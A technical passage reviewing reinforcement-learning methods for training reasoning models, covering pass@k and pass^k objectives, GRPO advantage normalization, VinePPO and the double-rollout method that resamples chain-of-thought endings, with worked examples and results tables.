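Milletarì and Kundu found a similar pattern in a newer model, Qwen-3.8-27b, on 507 business tasks. Reinforcement learning raised average accuracy in all five areas tested, for example from 64.0% to 67.9% in retail and from 47.9% to 62.4% in banking support. With five attempts per task, the difference in pass@k was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 attempts the original and trained models scored almost the same. The trained model scored higher on pass^k. It had become more consistent on tasks the original could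 already solve, but it did not solve many new ones.

A better average can also hide losses on individual tasks. In banking support, the observed pass rate rose on 69 tasks and fell on 28. Some of these changes were noise, since only 46 of the 104 tasks showed a statistically significant change in either direction.

### Reliability on easy questions

Reliability remains a problem for leading models even on questions that people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image prompts, grouped into families of four closely related questions. In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all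 the questions in a family. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistent score, 92.4%.

Much of the drop comes from requiring every attempt to succeed. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt would get four in a row right only 89% of the time, so the leading models could score 86% without being unusually erratic. They scored 100% when one success was enough, so there was no family they always failed. Weaker models were much less consistent. Across all 18 models, the gap between the score with retries and the consistent score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

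The exam probably overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This selection makes the exam better at finding unreliability but less representative of ordinary use. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

### Training directly for repeated success

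If users need repeatable answers, a developer might make pass^k the training objective. Reinforcement learning follows the gradient of the objective, the direction in which changing the model's weights raises it fastest. For a single prompt, the chain rule gives:

gradient of pass^k = k p^(k−1) × gradient of p

gradient of pass@k = k (1 − p)^(k−1) × gradient of p

For a single problem, the gradients of pass^k and pass@k point in the same direction as the gradient of the pass rate and differ only in size. That size determines how much each problem influences the combined update. Pass^k gives more influence to problems with high pass rates, and pass@k gives more to problems with low ones.

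The gradient of p also depends on the pass rate. In *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) estimate it by comparing the average gradient that makes correct rollouts more likely with the average gradient that makes incorrect ones more likely. They multiply the difference between these averages by q(1 − q), where q is the fraction of the group that is correct. Using p for that fraction, the full multiplier is p(1 − p) for ordinary training, k p^k (1 − p) for pass^k and k p (1 − p)^k for pass@k. With k = 4, this gives:

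| Pass rate | Ordinary training | Training on pass@4 | Training on pass^4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.163 | 0.00002 |
| 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.328 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.005 | 0.328 |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.00002 | 0.163 |

The multiplier for pass^k peaks at a pass rate of k/(k + 1), which is 0.8 when k is 4, so the model learns most from problems it already solves most of the time and almost nothing from hard ones. With k at 4 and a pass rate of 0.05, the training update is 2,000 times smaller than in ordinary training.

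A model learns little from reinforcement learning on problems it rarely solves. In *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Wu and Sun (2025) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to do medical calculations from patient notes. Across seven categories of question, the share the model could solve within 12 attempts before training (pass@12) closely tracked how much it improved (R² = 0.91). That share was only 3.4% for dosage conversion, and reinforcement learning left accuracy on that category at 7.5%. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 worked examples from all seven categories raised dosage accuracy to 75%, and reinforcement learning afterwards raised it to 80%. Training on pass^k would further weaken the signal from questions the model rarely solves, so it makes more sense once a model can often solve the problems.

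### How training on pass@k can reduce average accuracy

Training to raise pass@k can lower average accuracy, even though it pushes the model in the same direction as ordinary training on each prompt. All prompts share the same weights, so an update that helps with one problem can hurt another. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make the two objectives conflict when the gradients are averaged over many prompts.

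Suppose a training set has 90 easy problems with a pass rate of 0.9 and 10 hard ones with a pass rate of 0.1. An update raises the pass rate on every hard problem by two percentage points and lowers it on every easy problem by one. Average accuracy falls by 0.7 points. Average pass@8 rises by about 0.7 points, because the model still solves nearly every easy problem at least once in eight attempts. Average pass^8 falls by about 3.3 points, because it depends mainly on the easy problems.

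Barakat and colleagues observed the same trade-off in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on pass@8 for 500 steps, in five runs, and tested it on 500 competition problems with 32 rollouts each. Pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The cosine similarity between the gradients of pass@8 and average accuracy, which is negative when the two conflict, fell from +0.03 at the start to −0.25 at the end.

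Accuracy fell consistently across the runs, but there was no matching run trained on average accuracy to show how much of the fall was due to the objective. The negative similarity supports the proposed explanation. In a separate check on larger models, the team measured gradients only for very easy or very hard problems, which left 550 of 2,000 problems for an 8-billion-parameter model. Selecting problems this way makes a conflict easier to detect but does not show how common it is across a full range of problems.

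Training on pass^k carries the opposite risk. If easy and hard problems require conflicting changes to the weights, the easy ones will dominate the update, and the model may stop solving hard problems that it used to solve occasionally. Rewarding agreement among samples can cause a related loss of variety, even when no correct answer is known.

### Why multiplying rewards by the pass rate does nothing in GRPO

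A simpler way to reward consistency would be to multiply every correct reward by the group's pass rate, q. Each correct rollout would earn 0.25 if 4 of 16 were correct, and 0.75 if 12 were. But GRPO's normalization removes this scaling completely, so the multiplication would not make training favour problems that the model solves reliably.

With the original rewards of 1 and 0, the group mean is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). Multiplying the rewards by q also multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by q:

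new mean = q²

new standard deviation = q√(q(1 − q))

new advantage of a correct rollout = (q − q²) / (q√(q(1 − q))) = √((1 − q)/q)

new advantage of an incorrect rollout = (0 − q²) / (q√(q(1 − q))) = −√(q/(1 − q))

GRPO would have assigned these advantages anyway. In the group with 4 correct rollouts, the mean falls from 0.25 to 0.0625 and the standard deviation from 0.433 to 0.108, so a correct rollout's advantage is still (0.25 − 0.0625)/0.108 = +1.73. Multiplying every reward in a group by any other positive number also leaves the advantages unchanged.

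In practice, the cancellation can be slightly imperfect because many implementations, including the one in REIN, add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With one correct rollout in 16, a constant of 0.0001 reduces the advantages by less than 1%. The factor can have a larger effect if it doesn't multiply every part of the reward, such as a bonus for using the right format, because it then changes the balance between correctness and the bonus.

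A developer can preserve the factor's effect by applying it after GRPO calculates the advantages. Thrampoulidis and colleagues give a method for any objective that depends smoothly on the pass rate q. It multiplies each GRPO advantage by the objective's derivative at q and by √(q(1 − q)), which undoes the division by the standard deviation. For pass^4, the derivative is 4q³. In a group with 12 of 16 rollouts correct, each correct rollout gets +0.42 and each incorrect one gets −1.27. With 4 of 16 correct, the values shrink to +0.05 and −0.02.

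Another option is to leave out the division by the standard deviation. Multiplying the rewards by the pass rate p then has an effect. With large groups, the gradient becomes p times the gradient of p, which is half the gradient of p², so this amounts to training on pass^2.

Even then, every correct rollout in a group gets the same advantage. Suppose three of the four correct rollouts on Henry's trip place the second stop at mile 45 and subtract properly, while the fourth guesses 25. All four share the group's pass rate of 0.25, so no calculation based on that rate can identify the guess. Such a calculation can change how much the model learns from Henry's trip compared with other problems, but finding the lucky answer requires separate evidence about each rollout, which nested rollouts can provide.

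## Grading a chain of thought by resampling its ending

Nested rollouts provide that evidence but require extra sampling. Researchers first used them to grade every step of a solution, which took so many samples that it was practical only for short responses. The double-rollout method of Qian and colleagues grades each chain of thought once, near its end.

### Grading every step

PPO's value model often predicts poorly. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) compared its predictions with averages over 256 continuations from the same prefixes. For most of training, the value model for DeepSeekMath 7B picked the best of five possible next steps about as often as random guessing would.

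In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness. Their value model had to predict whether a stretch of reasoning had raised or lowered the chance of success. It was right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. Redesigning it to add up small changes token by token raised two Qwen3 models' maths scores by 7.0 and 8.4 points over ordinary PPO. The new design needs no extra rollouts, but in a controlled test it still predicted the direction of change correctly only 52.7% of the time.

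VinePPO replaces the value model with sampling. It splits a solution into steps, samples nine continuations from the start of each step, and takes the share that end correctly as the prefix value at that point. Each step then gets its own advantage:

advantage of a step = prefix value after the step − prefix value before it

Suppose a model solves the problem about Henry's trip half the time. Once it places the second stop at mile 45, the prefix value rises from 0.5 to 0.9. It then subtracts wrongly and answers 35, so the value falls to zero. The first step gets +0.4 and the second gets −0.9, whereas GRPO would penalize both equally. The model does not train on the continuations, which are used only to measure the steps.

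The extra sampling made each training step up to twice as long as in PPO for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time for the larger model and one third for the smaller. However, the responses were at most 1,024 tokens long. A longer chain of thought has more reasoning steps to grade and needs longer continuations, so doubling its length roughly quadruples the number of extra tokens. For a 10,000-token chain with 100 steps, sampling nine continuations per step would add about 4.5 million tokens.

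*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of points to grade by using longer segments. One version ends a segment after every five low-probability tokens, where the model could most easily have taken a different direction. Another builds a tree for each problem, with six opening segments, six second segments for each opening, and six endings for each of those, giving 216 complete rollouts. A segment's value is the average result of the branches that grow from it, and its advantage comes from comparing it with the other segments that share its starting point. The method trains the model on the branches instead of discarding them.

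With the first version, a 1.1-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% on GSM8K, compared with 45.7% for GRPO. But the method also trained only on low-probability tokens, and GRPO with that change alone reached 53.6%, which closes most of the 11-point gap.

The team used the tree version on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, with responses of up to 4,000 tokens. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, it scored 73.6% to GRPO's 62.0% with a 2,000-token limit, but the scores were nearly equal, at 84.8% and 84.0%, with a 32,000-token limit. The model had mainly become better at finishing within a tight limit.

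### One cut and eight new endings

Qian and colleagues wanted a method that would be affordable for chains of thought with tens of thousands of tokens. Each training step works as follows:

1. Sample 16 rollouts for each of 128 prompts and check their answers.
2. Cut each chain of thought after 90% of its length, and set aside everything after the cut.
3. Sample eight continuations from each prefix. Stop any that exceed a token cap, which is 10% of the original chain's length plus 1,000 tokens for maths or 4,000 for coding.
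4. Replace the rollout's reward with the share of its continuations that are correct.
5. Calculate the GRPO advantages from the new rewards.
6. If a rollout has a positive advantage but its original answer was wrong, replace it with one of its correct continuations, so that the model trains on the old prefix with a new ending.

The table shows this applied to a group of four rollouts on Henry's trip. The first two reach 25, but the second uses reasoning that rarely works. The third places both stops correctly but makes a mistake in the last subtraction. The fourth leaves out the second stop.

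| Original answer | GRPO reward | GRPO advantage | Correct continuations | New reward | New advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 1 | +1.00 | 8 of 8 | 1.000 | +1.09 |
| 25 | 1 | +1.00 | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | −0.47 |
| 35 | 0 | −1.00 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | +0.78 |
| 40 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 of 8 | 0.000 | −1.41 |

The new rewards have a mean of 0.5625 and a standard deviation of 0.40. The advantages of the second and third rollouts have changed sign, so training now makes the lucky answer less likely and the nearly correct solution more likely. Because the third rollout has a positive advantage but a wrong answer, one of its seven correct continuations replaces it, and the model trains on sound working that ends in 25.

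The second rollout stays as it is, although its answer is correct and its advantage is negative. Qian and colleagues found no need to replace such rollouts, and they want training to discourage premature guesses, even correct ones.

As in ordinary GRPO, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a detour gets as much credit as the recovery from it. VinePPO can credit them differently because it measures the value at more than one point in the rollout.

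### Why averaging the endings reduces luck

The variance formula for an estimated pass rate also applies to a prefix value, V. The reward from one ending and the mean reward from K independent endings both have an average of V, but the mean has a smaller variance:

variance with one ending = V(1 − V)

variance with K endings = V(1 − V) / K

New endings for the short, correct rollouts on hard problems were right 74% of the time. If V = 0.74 for a prefix, the standard deviation of a single reward is √(0.74 × 0.26), or 0.44. Averaging over eight endings reduces it to 0.16. Such a prefix will then usually get a reward between about 0.6 and 0.9, whereas ordinary GRPO would give it either 0 or 1.

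The new reward therefore gives the tokens in the prefix the same update on average, but with less noise. This is close to a standard result in statistics, the Rao–Blackwell theorem. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the theorem applies to reinforcement learning, where averaging over part of the randomness in an update reduces the variance without adding bias. Sampling eight endings approximates that average.

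The benefit depends on how much the prefixes differ. For rollouts from one prompt, the variance of the reward has two parts:

variance of the reward = variance of the prefix values + average of V(1 − V)

The first part reflects real differences between chains of thought, and the second is luck in the endings. If the measured prefix values in the group of four were exact, the total variance of 0.246 would be 0.160 from real differences and 0.086 from luck. Using eight endings reduces the luck to 0.011, so its share of the variance falls from 35% to 6%. If all four prefixes had the same value, all the variation in the rewards would be luck, even with eight endings.

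The token cap on each new ending can shift the average slightly. For a 10,000-token chain in a maths problem, the cap is 2,000 tokens, about twice what the original ending needed. If the model detects a mistake and starts again, it may run out of tokens before it answers. *ProbePO* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which uses a cutoff in a related method, explains that the average then measures success under the cutoff rule, not under ordinary sampling. In a replay of that method, 98% of continuations finished without needing the cutoff.

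How the software restarts the model can also affect the results. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) warns that feeding a prefix back in as text can give different results from resuming the original generation at that point.

GRPO's normalization changes the result more, because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which was 0.50 with the original rewards and 0.40 with the new ones. The same difference in reward therefore produces a larger difference in advantage. As a result, the new method gives some prompts more weight than ordinary GRPO would, and the two updates are only approximately equal on average.

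Normalization can also magnify the remaining sampling noise. Suppose 127 of the 128 continuations for a prompt are correct. Fifteen rollouts get a reward of 1, and the last gets 0.875. Under the standard formula, the last rollout's advantage is −3.87, the same as GRPO would give a single wrong answer among 15 right ones. If all 16 prefixes had a true value of 0.99, the chance of at least one failure would be 72% among the 128 continuations, compared with 15% among the 16 original rollouts. Qian and colleagues removed prompts that the model always or never solved before training, but as the model improves, it will solve some of the remaining prompts almost every time. A larger constant in the denominator, or no division by the standard deviation, would avoid the problem.

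### What trains the ending

The new reward has a weakness that the replacement in the sixth step appears to fix. Qian and colleagues report that replacing these rollouts improves training, but they do not derive why, so the following explanation is inferred from how the algorithm works.

The reward comes from the eight new endings, which the model samples without seeing the original ending. Once the prefix is fixed, the reward is independent of how the original rollout ended. A prefix with a value of 0.875 gets about the same reward whether its original ending reached 25 or 35. With the group's other rewards held fixed, the average update to the ending's tokens is:

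average update = average reward × average gradient of the ending's log-probability = V × 0 = 0

The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all possible endings add up to one. Suppose there is one right ending, with a probability of 7/8, and one wrong ending. If training rewards whichever ending the model samples, sampling the right ending shifts the model towards it by an amount proportional to 1/8, since it is already likely. Sampling the wrong ending shifts the model the other way by an amount proportional to 7/8. The model samples the right ending seven times as often, so the shifts cancel on average.

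If the original ending were not replaced, this reward would add noise to the training of the last tenth of the reasoning and the written answer, without any useful direction. Ordinary GRPO avoids this problem because its reward depends on the ending that the model trains on.

A rollout with a positive advantage has a reward above the group mean, so at least one of its continuations must be correct. If a correct continuation replaces the rollout's wrong ending, every rollout that training makes more likely has a correct answer. Wrong endings then no longer cancel the right ones, and the model learns to finish good reasoning correctly. The endings of rollouts with a negative advantage remain uninformative on average, which fits the finding that replacing correct answers in those rollouts was unnecessary.

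Another problem with this reasoning is that the same weights produce every part of a response, so a model that learns to reason better in the first 90% may also get better at writing the rest.

### Results in maths and coding

Qian and colleagues trained the two 30-billion-parameter models from their study of lucky answers, in separate experiments on DAPO's maths problems and on OpenCodeReasoning, a set of programming problems. They compared double rollouts with ordinary GRPO at 16 and at 128 rollouts per prompt. They tested the maths runs on three years of the AIME and the coding runs on two versions of LiveCodeBench.

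| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron, before training | 90.0% | 88.3% | 89.6% | 72.4% | 67.6% |
| Nemotron, GRPO | 91.7% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 72.5% | 70.9% |
| Nemotron, GRPO with 128 rollouts | 90.8% | 89.0% | 91.9% | 70.7% | 70.6% |
| Nemotron, double rollouts | 92.1% | 93.8% | 95.4% | 74.6% | 70.7% |
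| Qwen, before training | 92.5% | 83.8% | 87.1% | 68.3% | 66.3% |
| Qwen, GRPO | 93.3% | 88.5% | 89.0% | 74.4% | 70.8% |
| Qwen, GRPO with 128 rollouts | 90.4% | 87.1% | 87.5% | 72.2% | 74.1% |
| Qwen, double rollouts | 93.3% | 90.8% | 90.0% | 76.8% | 72.1% |

Double rollouts had the highest average in all four experiments. The largest gains were for Nemotron on AIME 2025 and 2026. For Qwen, double rollouts beat GRPO by only one point on AIME 2026. On LiveCodeBench v6, a form of GRPO beat double rollouts for both models, by 0.2 points for Nemotron and 2.0 for Qwen.

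Each AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Nemotron's lead of 3.9 points over GRPO on AIME 2026 is little more than one extra problem. Over all three years, its lead of 3.0 points is fewer than three problems out of 90. Repeated attempts at each problem make the scores more precise for these problems, but do not show how the models would do on others. Qian and colleagues also give one result per setting, with no measure of how much it would vary between training runs.

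The choice of checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, adds another uncertainty. Qian and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest total score on the three AIMEs for each maths run, and on the two LiveCodeBench versions for each coding run. Picking the best of several noisy scores makes every method look better than it is. The baselines' checkpoints were selected the same way, so the comparison between methods is distorted less than the scores themselves, but a method whose accuracy fluctuates more would still benefit more. Kazemnejad and colleagues avoided this by choosing checkpoints on separate validation problems.

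Double rollouts seem to do more than reduce noise, because GRPO with 128 rollouts had a lower average than double rollouts in every experiment. Averaging over 128 rollouts should reduce the noise from the endings as much as eight continuations would, and it should also reduce the noise from which chains of thought the model sampled. If noise were the only problem, GRPO with 128 rollouts should have done at least as well per training step.

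Chance could explain part of this, given the small tests and single runs. Replacing wrong endings could also explain some of it, because it gives the model corrected solutions that GRPO never trains on. To find out, researchers would need to test the new reward and the replacement each without the other, but Qian and colleagues give no figures for either test.

Double rollouts also tended to peak in fewer steps. The four GRPO runs peaked after 30, 45, 44 and 45 steps, and the double-rollout runs after 30, 18, 16 and 30, for totals of 164 and 94. If sampling takes 70% of the time in an ordinary step and double rollouts need twice as much sampling, each of their steps takes 1.7 times as long, which makes the total time about equal. In the experiment that produced the 95.4% score, however, both methods peaked at 30 steps, so double rollouts took considerably longer.

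### Where to cut and how many endings to sample

Qian and colleagues varied the position of the cut while training Nemotron on DAPO's problems.

| Share of the chain of thought kept | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–25% | worse than before training | worse than before training | worse than before training | – |
| 50% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
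| 75% | 92.5% | 91.5% | 93.8% | 92.6% |
| 90% | 92.1% | 93.8% | 95.4% | 93.8% |
| 99% | 93.5% | 90.0% | 90.6% | 91.4% |

When the prefix is 99% of the chain of thought, it often already contains the answer, so the new endings mostly repeat the original result. The reward is then close to that of ordinary GRPO, and the average score is also close to GRPO's 90.8%.

At 0%, all 16 prefixes consist of the prompt alone, so they have the same value. Any difference between their rewards is due to chance, but GRPO's normalization scales it up to full-sized advantages. The model would then learn from differences unrelated to its reasoning. This may not fully explain why accuracy fell, since replacement would still supply some correct rollouts to learn from.

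Cutting the chain of thought at 50%, 75% or 90% of its length gave averages within 1.2 points of one another, or about one problem in 90. Cutting at 90% takes much less compute than cutting at 50%, because eight continuations generate about 0.8 times as many tokens as the original chain of thought, rather than about four times as many.

The number of continuations made little difference once there were at least two.

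| Continuations per rollout | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 91.7% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 92.7% | 91.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| 4 | 92.7% | 91.7% | 94.0% | 92.8% |
| 8 | 92.1% | 93.8% | 95.4% | 93.8% |
| 16 | 91.5% | 92.9% | 95.2% | 93.2% |

The scores in the first row are identical to those of ordinary GRPO, and Qian and colleagues say that the method reduces to GRPO when there is only one continuation. This is true of the noise in the reward but not of the whole algorithm, because a single new ending would still be independent of the original one, and replacement would still apply. The difference in scores between one continuation and two therefore combines the effects of averaging and replacement.

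Together, the two tables are better evidence than the 95.4% score alone. They cover seven different double-rollout runs that kept at least half of the chain of thought, and all seven had a higher average than GRPO. This evidence is weakened by comparing all seven with the same single GRPO run.

### Rewarding short answers only when they are dependable

Rewards for brevity can favour lucky guesses. To prevent this, Qian and colleagues adapted a method by Arora and Zanette that penalizes the longer correct rollouts for a prompt.

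Their version gives a length bonus only to rollouts that have a positive advantage after resampling, so a guess that reaches the right answer after 3,000 tokens gets none of this bonus if its continuations usually fail. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of the eligible rollouts' lengths and rewards those shorter than the mean in proportion to how far below it they are. Longer ones get no penalty. In the strongest setting, a rollout one standard deviation shorter than the mean gained 3 points of reward, three times the most it could earn for being correct.

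Qian and colleagues call the qualifying rollouts reliably correct, but a positive advantage only means that a rollout scored above its group's average. On a hard prompt where the average reward is 0.2, a prefix that leads to the correct answer three times in eight would qualify. A minimum prefix value, such as 0.8, would enforce the intended rule more directly. The order of the calculations also matters, because if GRPO normalizes the rewards after adding the bonuses, a large bonus raises the group mean and can give a long but dependable rollout a negative advantage.

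On the AIME problems, Nemotron was more accurate at a given response length when trained with double rollouts than with GRPO and a length penalty, over the range of lengths that both covered. No double-rollout checkpoint averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens per problem, while GRPO with the penalty went below 15,000 at lower accuracy. The double-rollout method is therefore untested at much shorter response lengths.

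Qian and colleagues observed that GRPO with a length penalty usually drifts towards short, inaccurate responses, so a developer has to pick a good checkpoint early. Double-rollout training reached a steady state and then slowly improved. They suggest that longer training would shorten the responses further without losing accuracy, but all their runs stopped at 80 steps.

### Whether the extra sampling is worth its cost

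The number of extra tokens depends on where the cuts fall. Each continuation has to cover the part of the chain of thought after its cut, so if new endings are about as long as the originals:

extra tokens per original token = continuations per cut × sum of the fractions remaining after each cut

The table applies this formula to three methods. The VinePPO row uses measurements by Hu and colleagues, who counted an average of 27,265 continuations for 512 responses. That is nine continuations from each of about six points per response.

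| Method | Cuts per response | Continuations per cut | Extra tokens per original token | Continuations' share of all tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double rollouts | 1, at 90% | 8 | 0.8 | 44% |
| Five-cut reward | 5, evenly spaced | 4 | 10 | 91% |
| VinePPO | about 6, if evenly spaced | 9 | 27 | 96% |

The five-cut reward comes from *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* by Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), who measured the same 91% share. They tested whether such rewards still help when GRPO alone can use the same amount of compute for more training. Like VinePPO's, the reward credits each segment with the change in prefix value, and they added it to GRPO's usual advantage.

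After equal numbers of updates, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 1.5 points higher with the five-cut reward than with GRPO alone. But when both runs had generated the same number of tokens, the GRPO run had completed 584 updates and the five-cut run only 50, and the five-cut model scored 14.3 points lower.

Counting tokens exaggerates the disadvantage, because the model does not train on the continuations and software can generate many of them in parallel. For the same number of tokens, training took 0.14 GPU-hours with the five-cut reward and 0.43 with GRPO. At equal training time, the gap narrowed to 7.8 points, or 2.2 points with one continuation per cut instead of four. In a further test with longer responses, none of four versions of the reward beat GRPO in the same training time.

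These results may not hold for double rollouts, which use far fewer extra tokens. Singh and colleagues tested only models with up to 4 billion parameters and responses of at most 768 tokens, and they note that fewer cuts might give a better trade-off. But their results do show that a method can do better per training step, which is mainly what Qian and colleagues measured, and still do much worse at equal compute.

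Hu and colleagues found that a small amount of resampling could be worth the extra compute. Their method, ProbePO, resamples from at most five points for every eight responses, at places where the model was uncertain about its next tokens. It generates eight continuations from each point and averages their rewards. Because an average of only eight samples can be inaccurate, it moves that average a third of the way towards the group's mean reward. It then shifts credit between the parts of each response without changing the response's average advantage.

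After about 11 hours of training on the same hardware, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 80.0% on MATH-500 with ProbePO and 75.5% with GRPO. ProbePO led by an average of 2.0 percentage points across six maths benchmarks. Choosing the points at random lowered the six-benchmark average by more than a percentage point, and so did leaving out the correction towards the mean. On a 7-billion-parameter model, ProbePO averaged 19.3% on the same benchmarks using 231 GPU-hours, while VinePPO averaged 17.3% using 944.

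Qian and colleagues have not published a comparison at equal compute. Compared with double rollouts, their GRPO runs with 128 rollouts used about four times as much sampling, and the ordinary runs used about half as much. GRPO with 32 rollouts per prompt, or with twice as many prompts per step, would be a closer match.

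## Other ways of testing a partial chain of thought

The related methods below differ from double rollouts in which model finishes the reasoning, how much of the reasoning stays fixed, or what earns the reward. They all train on questions with a known correct answer, but Self-Consistency Sampling does not check its new endings against that answer.

| Method | New samples | Comparison | What earns the reward |
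| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-Consistency Sampling | The end of the reasoning, with noise added to the image | The new answers with one another | Few distinct answers |
| Transfer reward | The end of the reasoning, written by a different model | That model's answer with the correct one | A correct answer |
| Answer-consistent RL | The final answer only, with the options in a new order | The old and new answers with each other and with the correct one | Mainly correct answers, with a little for agreeing on a wrong one |
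| Reference-answer probability | None | None | A high probability of the correct answer after the reasoning |

### Rewarding endings that agree

Wang, Xu and colleagues designed Self-Consistency Sampling for multiple-choice questions about images. In their most successful experiment, they kept the first 80% of each response, added random noise to the image and sampled a new ending. They did this four times per response, with a different amount of noise each time. If A is the number of distinct answers among the new endings, N the number of options and c a weight, the response earns a bonus on top of its accuracy reward:

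bonus = c(N − A) / N

With four options, the bonus is 0.75c if all the new endings agree and 0.25c if they give three different answers. The bonus does not depend on which answer is correct. A wrong response with unanimous endings therefore gets 0.75c in total, while a correct response whose endings give three different answers gets 1 + 0.25c, so the wrong response scores higher if c exceeds 2. Wang, Xu and colleagues do not report c, and elsewhere in the paper they give the formula without dividing by N, which would lower the threshold to 0.5.

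Under GRPO, even a tiny bonus c can reward consistently wrong answers. Suppose all 16 rollouts for a prompt are wrong, and eight have endings that all agree while the other eight each have endings with three different answers. Without the bonus, the group would give no learning signal. With it, the consistent rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the others −1 for any positive c, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

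The published algorithm also compares the new answers only with one another, so a response that correctly guesses option B still gets the full bonus if all four new endings choose C. Counting correct endings, as double-rollout RL does, would avoid both problems.

The bonus raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on six benchmarks by very different amounts, depending on the training algorithm. The gain was largest with RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the mean of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation.

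| Algorithm | Without the bonus | With the bonus | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLOO | 57.8% | 65.5% | 7.7 |
| REINFORCE++ | 60.9% | 62.9% | 2.0 |
| REINFORCE++-baseline | 61.3% | 63.0% | 1.7 |
| GRPO | 63.6% | 64.5% | 0.9 |

RLOO had the most room to improve. On its own, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning (58.6%) and reduced the model's ScienceQA score from 73.7% to 53.9%. The bonus recovered about three quarters of that loss. The GRPO gain comes from the best of six combinations of cut position and number of endings, which scored between 63.2% and 64.5%. The combination that worked best with RLOO scored lowest with GRPO, slightly below GRPO without the bonus.

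With RLOO, resampling from a cut alone added 5.2 points, image noise alone added 5.0, and the two together added 7.7, so their benefits partly overlap. Training took 38% longer. Human reviewers found flawed reasoning in 21.2% of correct answers after training, compared with 25.0% for the original model. They did not check a model trained with RLOO alone, so the improvement may not be due to the bonus.

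Noisy images would cause more trouble if the model trained on the responses to them. *NoisyGRPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to the images when it samples these responses, to make rollouts more varied. The update then treats a response to a noisy image as if the model had seen the clean one, which biases the advantages. *NoisyGRPO* corrects for this by giving more credit to responses sampled with less noise. Self-Consistency Sampling avoids the mismatch because it uses the noisy continuations only to calculate the bonus.

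### Does flawed reasoning scatter its answers?

The bonus can separate sound from flawed reasoning only if flawed reasoning leads to several different answers. Wang, Xu and colleagues assumed this and tested only whether sound reasoning leads to a single answer. They did count distinct answers on four benchmarks after cutting responses at various points, but they combined responses with right and wrong answers.

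Their calculation treats all the wrong options as equally likely. If the model guesses blindly among four options, four endings give an average of 4 × (1 − 0.75⁴) = 2.7 distinct answers, for an average bonus of 0.32c. But if flawed reasoning leads to the same wrong option 90% of the time, the average falls to 1.4 distinct answers and the bonus rises to 0.65c, close to the maximum of 0.75c.

Such concentration is plausible. Once a response about Henry's trip has left out the second stop, most continuations will reach 40. Likewise, if a model misreads a diagram early in its response, every continuation starts from the same mistake. Adding noise to the image might expose a misreading that depends on a faint detail, but it probably wouldn't expose one that the model makes with every version of the image.

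Endings will also agree if the model settles on an answer before it starts to reason. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found that after RLVR, the answer depended very little on the reasoning in 18 of their 40 text-only tasks, with a score below 0.1 on a scale where 0 means no dependence. On tasks like these, the bonus would be high even if the reasoning was poor.

### Having another model finish the reasoning

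Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, argue that robust reasoning should also be useful to a different model. Their method, RLTR, cuts each response at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and has a second model, the receiver, write one continuation. In the main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the receiver, whose weights stayed fixed. Apart from a reward for correct formatting, the total is:

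reward = 0.1 × (1 if the original answer is correct) + 1.0 × (1 if the receiver's answer is correct)

Suppose a response places both of Henry's stops correctly but gets the last subtraction wrong and answers 35. Its reward is still 1.0 if the receiver completes the working correctly. A response that guesses the correct answer, 25, gets only 0.1 if the receiver can't reach 25 from the response's prefix. If the response and the receiver give the same wrong answer, the reward is 0.

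A single continuation is as random as a single original answer, so this method does not average out randomness as double rollouts do. If it helps, that is probably mainly because it evaluates responses earlier, or by what a weaker model can do with them.

Lee and colleagues measured average accuracy and the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 samples. The last two rows come from a separate experiment with Llama models.

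| Test | Original model | RLVR | RLTR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500, average | 71.0% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
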